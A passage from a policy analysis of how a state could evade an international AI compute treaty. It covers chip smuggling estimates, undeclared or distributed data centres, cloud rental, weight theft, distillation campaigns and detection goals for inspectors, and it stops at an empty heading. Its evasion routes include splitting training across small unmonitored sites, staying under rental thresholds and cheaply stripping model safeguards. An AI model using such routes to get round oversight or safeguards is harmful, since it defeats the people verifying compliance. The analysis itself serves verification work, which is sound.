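CNAS estimated the scale of chip smuggling with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculate a total, and repeat this many times to show how the totals vary. In 2023, its researchers simulated two pathways and concluded that a concerted effort could bring in from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. They estimated a 50 per cent chance that such an effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. In a 2025 CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist updated the model with evidence from news reports and online listings.

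| Input for 2024 | Many small sellers | Cloud companies acting as fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Number involved | 38 to 150 | 1 to 10 |
| Chips each obtains | 17 to 1,000 a month | 10,000 to 100,000 a year |
| Share sent to China | All | 40 to 99 per cent |
| Chance that smugglers use the pathway | 95 per cent | 20 per cent |

The new median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, 11 times the earlier one, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because the inputs are uncertain. For the small sellers, multiplying the lowest values together gives about 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million. Grunewald and Fist warn that they looked for ways smuggling could succeed, and so probably underestimated the difficulties. They allowed a 5 per cent chance that their whole framework was wrong.

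Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, covers chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. It counts H100-equivalents, so a B200 counts as more than one chip. One method started with known cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The other estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

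For 2024 alone, Epoch's median was 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure of 140,000. Epoch took much of its information about the number of sellers and their sales from the CNAS work, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, but also started from the CNAS estimate.

The uncertainty hardly matters for a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because even the bottom of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for 290 clusters of 1,000 H100s. It matters much more for the largest runs, because the bottom of the range would fill five clusters of 50,000 and the top, 1.6 million, would fill 32.

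### Why known cases cannot show the total

The cases in Epoch's database add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent and a note gives 10 to 60, with a median of about 25 per cent in both. Epoch based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling, but 3 million if they detect 10 per cent. As with hidden nuclear plants, nobody can calculate the detection rate from the known cases alone, because that would require knowing how many went undetected.

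A rise in known cases can also mean either more smuggling or more investigators. Grunewald and Fist reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Its export enforcement budget in 2024 was about $55 million. Cases can take a long time to become public, so the counts for recent years may be too low.

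The known total could also be too high. Nearly 90 per cent of it comes from two sets of allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of them. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in December 2026, but *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) found that the number of diverted chips was still unknown.

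Documents can show that a route exists without showing how much passes along it. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, under contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). It also found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. These figures are far smaller than Epoch's, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and considered it almost certain that the true volume was higher.

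Trade statistics give another partial view. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Investigators can find this gap without visiting either country and use it to decide where to look, but it does not prove smuggling, since the two customs services may classify the same goods differently.

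### Keeping track of chips

An agreement could give inspectors a list of chips to check, which export-control officials have lacked. CNAS proposed such a register in 2023, with random inspections. If S is the number of registered chips, N is the number missing and p is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, the number of inspections is:

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Inspectors would need to check 229 chips out of a million to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that 10,000 were missing. For the same chance of detecting that 1,000 were missing, the number in the smaller training run, they would need to check about 2,300. This is still manageable, and CNAS suggested that owners could post the selected chips to an inspection office at short notice. The method cannot detect chips that never entered the register, so it depends on manufacturers reporting every chip they make.

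Software might do some of the work of tracking chips. Grunewald and Fist recommended location verification, in which a chip exchanges signals with trusted computers at known places. The reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each computer. A chip that stops replying may have broken down or moved, so investigators would have a lead but not proof of a violation. The method also does not reveal what the chip is calculating.

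In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification on restricted chips within six months. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was still urging Congress to pass it in a 2026 report. In October 2026, Tavenner reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly favoured location verification.

### An undeclared data centre

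A state might already have chips from before the agreement, or it might divert them from declared sites. It would still need a building, electricity, cooling and network equipment. It could probably install a cluster of 1,000 H100s in an existing building within weeks or months. A cluster of 50,000 would need a large power connection, which could take longer to build than the training run would last.

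Electricity can reveal a large site in two ways. A building may use more electricity than its stated purpose requires, as at Tarmiya, or a company may own more chips than its buildings could power. Grunewald gives the example of a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken over 100 megawatts, but all the data centres in Thailand together had only a few hundred.

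*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that power monitoring is ready to be used to find large clusters and that infrared images could show the heat from undeclared ones. But climate simulation and other scientific computing can use power in much the same way as AI training, and no published study has measured how often power monitoring would misidentify one as the other. Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit suspicious buildings, as IAEA inspectors have in many states under the Additional Protocol.

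The smaller cluster, at 1 megawatt, would be much harder to find. Inspectors would do better to look for missing chips and question people who might have worked on the run. The detection goal for an undeclared data centre should specify a size, because a method that reliably finds a 60-megawatt site may be almost useless for finding a 1-megawatt one.

### Training spread over several sites

A state may not need to put all its chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, so developers connect them with very fast links, usually in one data centre. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. In their experiments with small language models, eight groups performed as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data.

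Prime Intellect, an American company, tried a similar method over the internet in late 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using up to 14 servers at a time on three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is above the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and about a seventeenth of its ceiling. The chips ran at 36 to 41 per cent of their top speed, close to the 40 per cent that Grunewald and Fist assume for ordinary clusters, so spreading them out reduced efficiency very little.

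Each server held eight H100s, half the number the draft would leave unmonitored. A rule applied to each site separately would have missed the whole run. Under such a rule, a state could assemble 1,000 H100s at 63 small, unmonitored sites. The experiment does not prove that a run at the ceiling would work this way, since larger models have more data to exchange. But it is now two years old and relied on computers from 30 independent providers. A government that controlled every site and the network between them would find it easier.

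An agreement could respond by counting together all the chips that work on the same model, wherever they are. Inspectors would then need to find out which sites are connected, which their tools currently do poorly. Billing records cover one provider at a time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when several providers share the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes finding large, scattered collections of chips and finding hidden data centres under the same goal.

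Spreading the chips also creates risks for the state, because more sites require more leases, deliveries and staff, and a discovery at one could lead inspectors to the rest. A rule based on large clusters would still help against the largest runs, since 50,000 H100s in groups of 16 would require more than 3,000 sites. The rule would be much less reliable against a run at the draft ceiling.

### Rented computing power abroad

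On this path, the state or one of its companies rents chips in another country, trains the model remotely and copies the weights home. The renter needs money and an internet connection, and can start as soon as it finds a provider with enough chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting chips for the smaller run would cost about $1.4 million, compared with $31 million to buy them. For the larger run, renting would cost about $140 million, compared with $1.6 billion to buy.

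Chinese companies have used this path openly, because renting chips abroad was generally lawful until November 2026. The House Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was using a cloud company that was installing about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. It also cites reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power.

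This can make evidence from finished models harder to interpret. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of the chips in models made in China. Such traces might help show which type of chip a developer used, but on their own they would not show whether the developer had smuggled the chips into China or rented them elsewhere.

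In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that it was inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip but let the same customer use it remotely. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

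The Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across connected data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. A customer just below the threshold could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. The threshold may suit an effort to slow the largest Chinese developers, but it would be too high to enforce the draft treaty's ceiling.

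The rule covers computing power that a company obtains indirectly through a third party, but a customer could still divide its work among unconnected providers, none of which would see the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes identity checks as straightforward for one provider but difficult to coordinate between providers. Carnegie also warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent chips inside the United States.

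Inspectors in the customer's country would find no chips or unusual electricity use. The evidence would be abroad, in the provider's records. An agreement would therefore need the countries that host data centres to join or at least cooperate, even if they develop no advanced AI. Providers could add up chip-hours and report large customers without seeing their data or code.

### Domestic chip production outside the agreement

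A state that makes its own chips no longer depends on foreign chip sellers, but this path is the slowest for a state without a chip industry. The state needs factories, chipmaking equipment, design software and high-bandwidth memory, which stores data close to the processor. China made chip production a priority in its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan. In 2024, it spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign equipment companies. In its 2026 report, the House Select Committee found that China still could not make 5-nanometre chips at scale and had almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory.

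The committee describes Huawei's leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, as roughly comparable to an H100, and cites an American official estimate that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. This is far below American output, but if the comparison is right, it could still supply a forbidden training run. A quarter of those chips would be enough for the larger run, and the smaller one would need less than two days' production.

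Domestic manufacturing capacity also doesn't account for chips that a state gets from abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million key components of Huawei's processors after another Chinese firm, Sophgo, ordered them as its own products. Grunewald and Fist estimated that these components could go into 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, about four to six times Huawei's estimated production for 2025. Inspectors who looked only at Chinese factories would have missed the components. The November rule tightened the checks that manufacturers must make on such orders.

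China can also obtain some advanced chips lawfully. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, provides for case-by-case review of applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China. A condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. The House Select Committee cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Chinese firms, but Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 had arrived. Under an agreement, these imports would belong in the declared stock.

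A chip factory is large and depends on complex equipment from a few suppliers, so equipment purchases are probably the best early sign of undeclared production. Even a well-known supplier can break export rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in February BIS fined Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of machinery to China through a Korean subsidiary.

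Once the equipment is in a factory, outsiders struggle to check how the owner uses it. American officials need China's permission to inspect equipment there. Getting it can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort the officials during the inspection. An agreement would have to provide quicker access and a way to compare each factory's output with the chips that reach declared data centres. Without that comparison, a few thousand chips could go missing, deliberately or not, even if the state kept every factory open to visitors.

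Export controls may slow this path further. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expected Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban exports to China of the most sophisticated lithography machines it can still buy from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese firms are developing replacements and already sell some etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. As Chinese equipment improves, inspectors will have fewer foreign purchases to trace and will need to rely more on factory visits.

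## Paths through model weights, data and people

All five paths through computing power include a large training run, the step inspectors are most likely to notice. A state can skip that step by obtaining a model someone else has trained. It might steal the weights of one of the best models or download those of a slightly weaker one, and it can improve either by training it on a stronger model's answers. Better data and more skilled staff also help, but only if the state also has a model and chips. The detection goals below are also new.

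### Stealing a finished model

A thief who copies the weights of a finished model gets the results of all the developer's training. But the thief doesn't get the developer's code, its training data or the people who know why the model works, and so can't easily make the next version. A stolen model normally falls behind within months, but it keeps its lead if an agreement stops everyone else from advancing.

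The thief also needs chips. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size, but the largest openly published model, Kimi-K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a rough idea. It has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them would hold the weights and 40 would leave some memory for running the model. That is more than twice the 16 that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, but 40 H100s cost only about $1.3 million in 2025. With 1,000 H100s, enough for the smaller training run in the previous section, the thief could run 25 copies, each serving many requests at once. A small cluster is enough to test a stolen model or train another model on its outputs, but using it on a national scale would take a large one.

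In 2024 the RAND Corporation sorted potential thieves into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states on a top-priority operation. It described a matching level of security for each class and judged that no developer could yet reach the highest level, which would take years of work and help from governments. RAND distinguished the classes partly by how much money and how many skilled people an attacker had, but AI has since weakened that distinction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone criminals and activists running campaigns against many victims at once, which would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

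Developers have improved their security too. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter standard meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that American developers have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to catch disloyal staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that attackers had manipulated the company's models into revealing protected reasoning, but had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. This is mildly reassuring about one group of attackers, but a firm can only report the intrusions it notices, and the most capable states are the most likely to go unnoticed.

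The technical objective is to detect the removal of weights from the place where an approved developer keeps them. The developer has the best chance of detecting it. Sending 2.8 terabytes takes more than six hours at a gigabit a second, so a firm that limits and monitors outgoing data has some time to react. Intelligence services might learn of a theft later, when the thief starts using the model. Inspectors who found an unapproved model could compare it with the original if both owners allowed it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists fingerprinting, which looks for traits that link one model to another, among the tools for this. But if a government takes the weights from an approved developer on its own territory, it may order the firm to keep quiet, and inspectors would then need their own monitoring at the site.

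### Starting from a model that anyone can download

A state may gain little by stealing a model if it can download one nearly as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They trailed by 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

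The gap varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a gap of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which test visual and spatial reasoning. Kimi-K3 did better than average when Moonshot announced it in July. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

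Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Luong (2026, *Two Loops*) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many people run reduced versions on their own computers, where no provider sees how they use them.

Under the end point proposed earlier, a state completes a path when it makes a downloaded model clearly more capable, not when it downloads the model. It would do this by further training, usually in several stages. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, lists the stages for GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026. The model first learned to imitate good answers. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This covered reasoning, then acting as an agent, and finally general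 tasks.

The first stage takes little compute. The amount, again at six operations per weight for each token, depends on how many weights the model uses, and many large models use only some of their weights at a time. Suppose the model uses 100 billion. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, OpenThoughts 3, a public set of worked reasoning problems from 2025, contains about 10 billion tokens. Training on all of it once would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do it in about four hours.

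Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to produce each attempt before it can learn from it. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, which brings the total to eight. At that rate, the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would allow about 12.5 million attempts at 10,000 tokens each, but only 12,500 at 10 million tokens each, a length that CNAS also considers. The limit would therefore restrict training on long and difficult work much more than training on short puzzles, and the long work is probably more worrying.

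Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that no limit on training compute could prevent it. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers did it with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Removing safeguards doesn't make the model more capable, so it wouldn't complete a path, but it lets people use abilities the developer tried to block.

For this path, the technical objective is to detect further training beyond the permitted limit. Downloading the model is lawful, so neither its publisher nor foreign governments would see anything wrong at that point, and the publisher can't see what happens afterwards. Detection would therefore fall to inspectors. At a declared data centre, they could compare the register of work with the hours the chips ran. At a hidden site, they would first have to find the chips, which the state might need for only a few days.

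### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Developers who use a rival's paid service as the teacher usually see only the words it produces, so their method today is closer to generating synthetic data, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out.

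According to CNAS, a teacher model can write new training material, supply the reasoning behind its answers, remove errors from existing data, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. All four techniques are lawful and ordinary. Developers use them to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and some sell tools that let customers do the same.

American developers reported much larger unauthorised campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic's September report gave higher numbers:

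| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the rise may be due to better detection, as with chip smuggling. Other firms have had similar experiences. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's September case began in early July.

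One reason for this is a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer that collects Claude's answers uses Anthropic's chips to produce its training data and saves its own chips for other work.

CNAS quotes Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If the student model uses 100 billion weights per token, training on all those tokens would take between 9 × 10²² and 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the draft treaty's limit on further training. CNAS argues that even divided among the three companies, the February total would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to teach its R1 model by imitation. But the shares were unequal, and DeepSeek had only 150,000 of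 the exchanges. If those were of average length, they held between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's set. The February figures are therefore strong evidence about MiniMax but much weaker evidence about DeepSeek.

### How much distillation transfers

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and believe that the Chinese government probably knew about it. One analyst disagrees sharply with them about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. If they are right about Moonshot, a state that downloads the best open model may already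 be benefiting from someone else's distillation.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) gives most of the credit to the developers' own work, arguing that another model's answers mostly help a new model get started and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the new model's own attempts. If so, losing access to Western models would do little damage to that later stage. But the two stages overlap. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade work for reinforcement learning, and grading a long programming job takes a very capable model.

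It is also unclear how close the student can come to the teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original and seem comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

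Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much, because the differences can have several explanations. For example, Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming is easier to learn from another model's outputs, or because Chinese developers cared more about it.

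Anthropic's experiments found that distillation can improve a student model's general reasoning. The student could become more useful for dangerous biological or cyber work even if the answers it learned from barely mentioned those subjects, and the teacher model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading people that its rivals depend on its products, and it supports export controls on chips, but it also acknowledges that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Distillation is most useful to a state that already has a good base model and a computing cluster, and of little use to a state with neither.

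### Who can see distillation happening

The technical objective is to detect the large-scale collection of a restricted model's answers to train another model. The company that runs the restricted model can see what its customers ask, how they pay, where they connect from and how their behaviour changes. Tens of thousands of similar questions from hundreds of linked accounts look suspicious even if each question looks innocent on its own. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic had more warning than most detection methods would give an inspector.

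This view is incomplete when customers reach a model through other companies. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' questions, or the answers they receive, with the developers of the models it offers. A campaign spread over several providers may look small to each one. The three agencies therefore recommend that companies pool their evidence, and a government can add its own intelligence.

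An inspector would see very little at the student's end. The training run might be within the permitted limit, and its data would be ordinary text. Inspectors with access to the data could look for phrases or patterns typical of the teacher, but these would not show whether the developer had obtained the answers lawfully. Most of the evidence would have to come from the teacher's owner, and the accused state could dispute it. For example, OpenAI linked its September case to Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. The IAEA has had similar arguments with Russia over foreign intelligence.

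Limiting access may work better than detection. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the public. When its safeguards disrupted Zhipu's attempts to learn cyber skills from Fable, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A restriction that covers only one developer may therefore lead the state to distill another developer's model instead. An agreement could apply the same rule to every model above the end point.

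### Data as an input

Training data comes from many places besides other companies' models. Developers buy specialised collections, such as scientific measurements or private code, and pay experts to write difficult tasks with answers that a program can check. They also generate data with models, including their own. RLHF Book shows how these generated datasets have grown, from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3. The average number of tokens per prompt rose from about 190 to more than 8,000, mainly because later sets include long chains of reasoning.

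Good tasks take a lot of expert time. Each research problem in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI models, took about 30 hours to design and build. At the paper's rate of $119 an hour for expert labour, 10,000 tasks of that standard would cost a state about $36 million, a little more than the 1,000 H100s for a run at the draft ceiling. Most training tasks are probably simpler, but the example shows why developers like to have a stronger model write them.

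China has few companies that supply expert-written tasks, which CNAS takes as a sign that its developers depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that such an industry would appear if there were demand for it, and that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback. The shortage fits both views, since developers have little reason to pay experts while answers from a rival's model are cheap. An analyst who treated the shortage as permanent would probably overestimate how long the path takes.

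Data can make training quicker or improve the result, but it does not form a path of its own, because someone still has to train a model on it. The closest thing to an exception is a collection of a restricted model's answers. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of such records can distil a model without querying it but still has to do the training, so this is the distillation path with a different first step.

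The technical objective is to detect when someone acquires data meant to produce a forbidden ability. Suppliers are best placed to notice, since they know what customers ask them to write, and a developer may discover that someone is selling its model's answers. Inspectors could examine the datasets listed for a declared run. A large order for tasks on designing viruses would stand out, but most tasks that teach a model to program or plan would look the same in a lawful project. The evidence would usually be too weak to support an accusation, though it might help inspectors decide which site to visit.

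### People and what they know

A.Q. Khan carried out the best-known theft of nuclear know-how. In the early 1970s, he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan still needed years of work, many engineers and a large purchasing operation before its plant at Kahuta could make highly enriched uranium in the 1980s.

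Libya later bought centrifuges, parts and designs from Khan's network but, unlike Pakistan, it lacked the engineers to turn the designs into machines. It also lacked the industry to make good use of what it bought, and it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003.

A stolen AI method may be useful much sooner, because a developer with enough chips can try it without building a factory. The transformer is estimated to have cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. If a secret discovery with the same effect leaked, a training run that would have taken 29 days on 1,000 H100s could take four days. The recipient would still need the chips and someone able to make the method work on them.

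Know-how can leave in files or in people's heads. In January 2026, an American court convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the House Select Committee, the engineer was secretly chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up at the time. The conviction was the first in America for economic espionage involving AI. Hiring is much harder to police than theft, since researchers routinely change jobs and countries lawfully, and an agreement can't make them forget what they have learned.

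Like data, skilled people shorten paths without forming one themselves, because they still need chips or weights. An insider who steals the weights is following the theft path. However, this distinction can mislead analysts who use a time limit. If a state would need eight years to train a forbidden model alone but three with experienced recruits, the recruits bring the path inside the IAEA's old five-year limit, and it would look like a new path on the analysts' list. Whenever a group of experts moves, analysts therefore need to reconsider the paths they excluded as well as those they kept.

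The technical objective for people is to detect the transfer of restricted methods and recruitment for undeclared work. An employer can notice unusual copying of files, and colleagues may notice more. Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan in the Netherlands, warned their employer about him in the 1970s, but nobody stopped Khan. An AI agreement would need to give someone in Veerman's position a way to report directly to the inspectorate. States' counter-intelligence services are better placed than inspectors to investigate individuals.

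Inspectors can look for public changes. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. Job advertisements can be useful too. The House Select Committee cites a report that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, where an American official believed it was keeping banned chips. An advertisement gives inspectors a place to ask about, though it doesn't prove that the chips are there.

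### Whether AI can replace scarce researchers

If AI models can do a researcher's work, a state will need fewer recruits. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures one part of that work, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Its eight new research problems cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It decides what to try and describes the experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 or 120 hours in all, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding model and the same limits. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

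They then compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, while a human expert cost $9,123. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

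Measured by final score alone, the models' performance relative to the experts improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of speeding up. The models also rarely checked whether an improvement was just luck, while the strongest experts measured the random variation first and ignored any improvement smaller than that. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a really new idea. Neither did any of the experts' solutions, so this may be due to the problems and the time limit as much as to the models.

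TasteVal supplies a clear problem and a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by about half, with Claude Opus 5.0 dropping from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores. TasteVal also doesn't test skill at choosing which problem to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time over 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans.

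AI could therefore already replace some of the staff a state would need to improve a downloaded model, since further training involves many well-defined experiments of this kind. It is less clear whether AI could replace the people who choose a research direction or keep 1,000 chips working together, because a test on one chip cannot measure those abilities. Choosing better experiments saves computing during research, but it speeds up the final training run only if it leads to a better training method.

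Chinese developers already use American models for such work. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to study model designs and build environments for reinforcement learning, and that SenseTime had used it to launch and monitor training runs. A state could also download an open-weight model and use that. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months on TasteVal too, and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, the best open-weight model would have a multiplier of about 0.9 when the best closed model had 2.3. A multiplier of 0.9 is close to that of the best human expert on each problem.

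For AI used in this way, the technical objective is to detect research meant to make forbidden training easier. A company that provides a model can see when a customer uses it to design training runs, as Anthropic did. If the state runs the model on its own chips, only inspectors with access to the site's records could detect the work, and they would still have to distinguish it from research the agreement allows.

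## Ranking the AI paths of an invented state

Merovia is an imaginary country with 100,000 H100s in declared data centres. It has no factory that can make advanced chips, and its developers may lawfully download open-weight models. It has joined an agreement with the limits in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. A few foreign developers are allowed to keep running closed models that are better than anything free to download. Merovia completes a path when it has the weights of an unapproved model clearly more capable than those that could be downloaded when the agreement began, which is the end point proposed earlier.

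Every grade and probability below is illustrative. Some have published evidence behind them and others are guesses.

### Five paths and their scores

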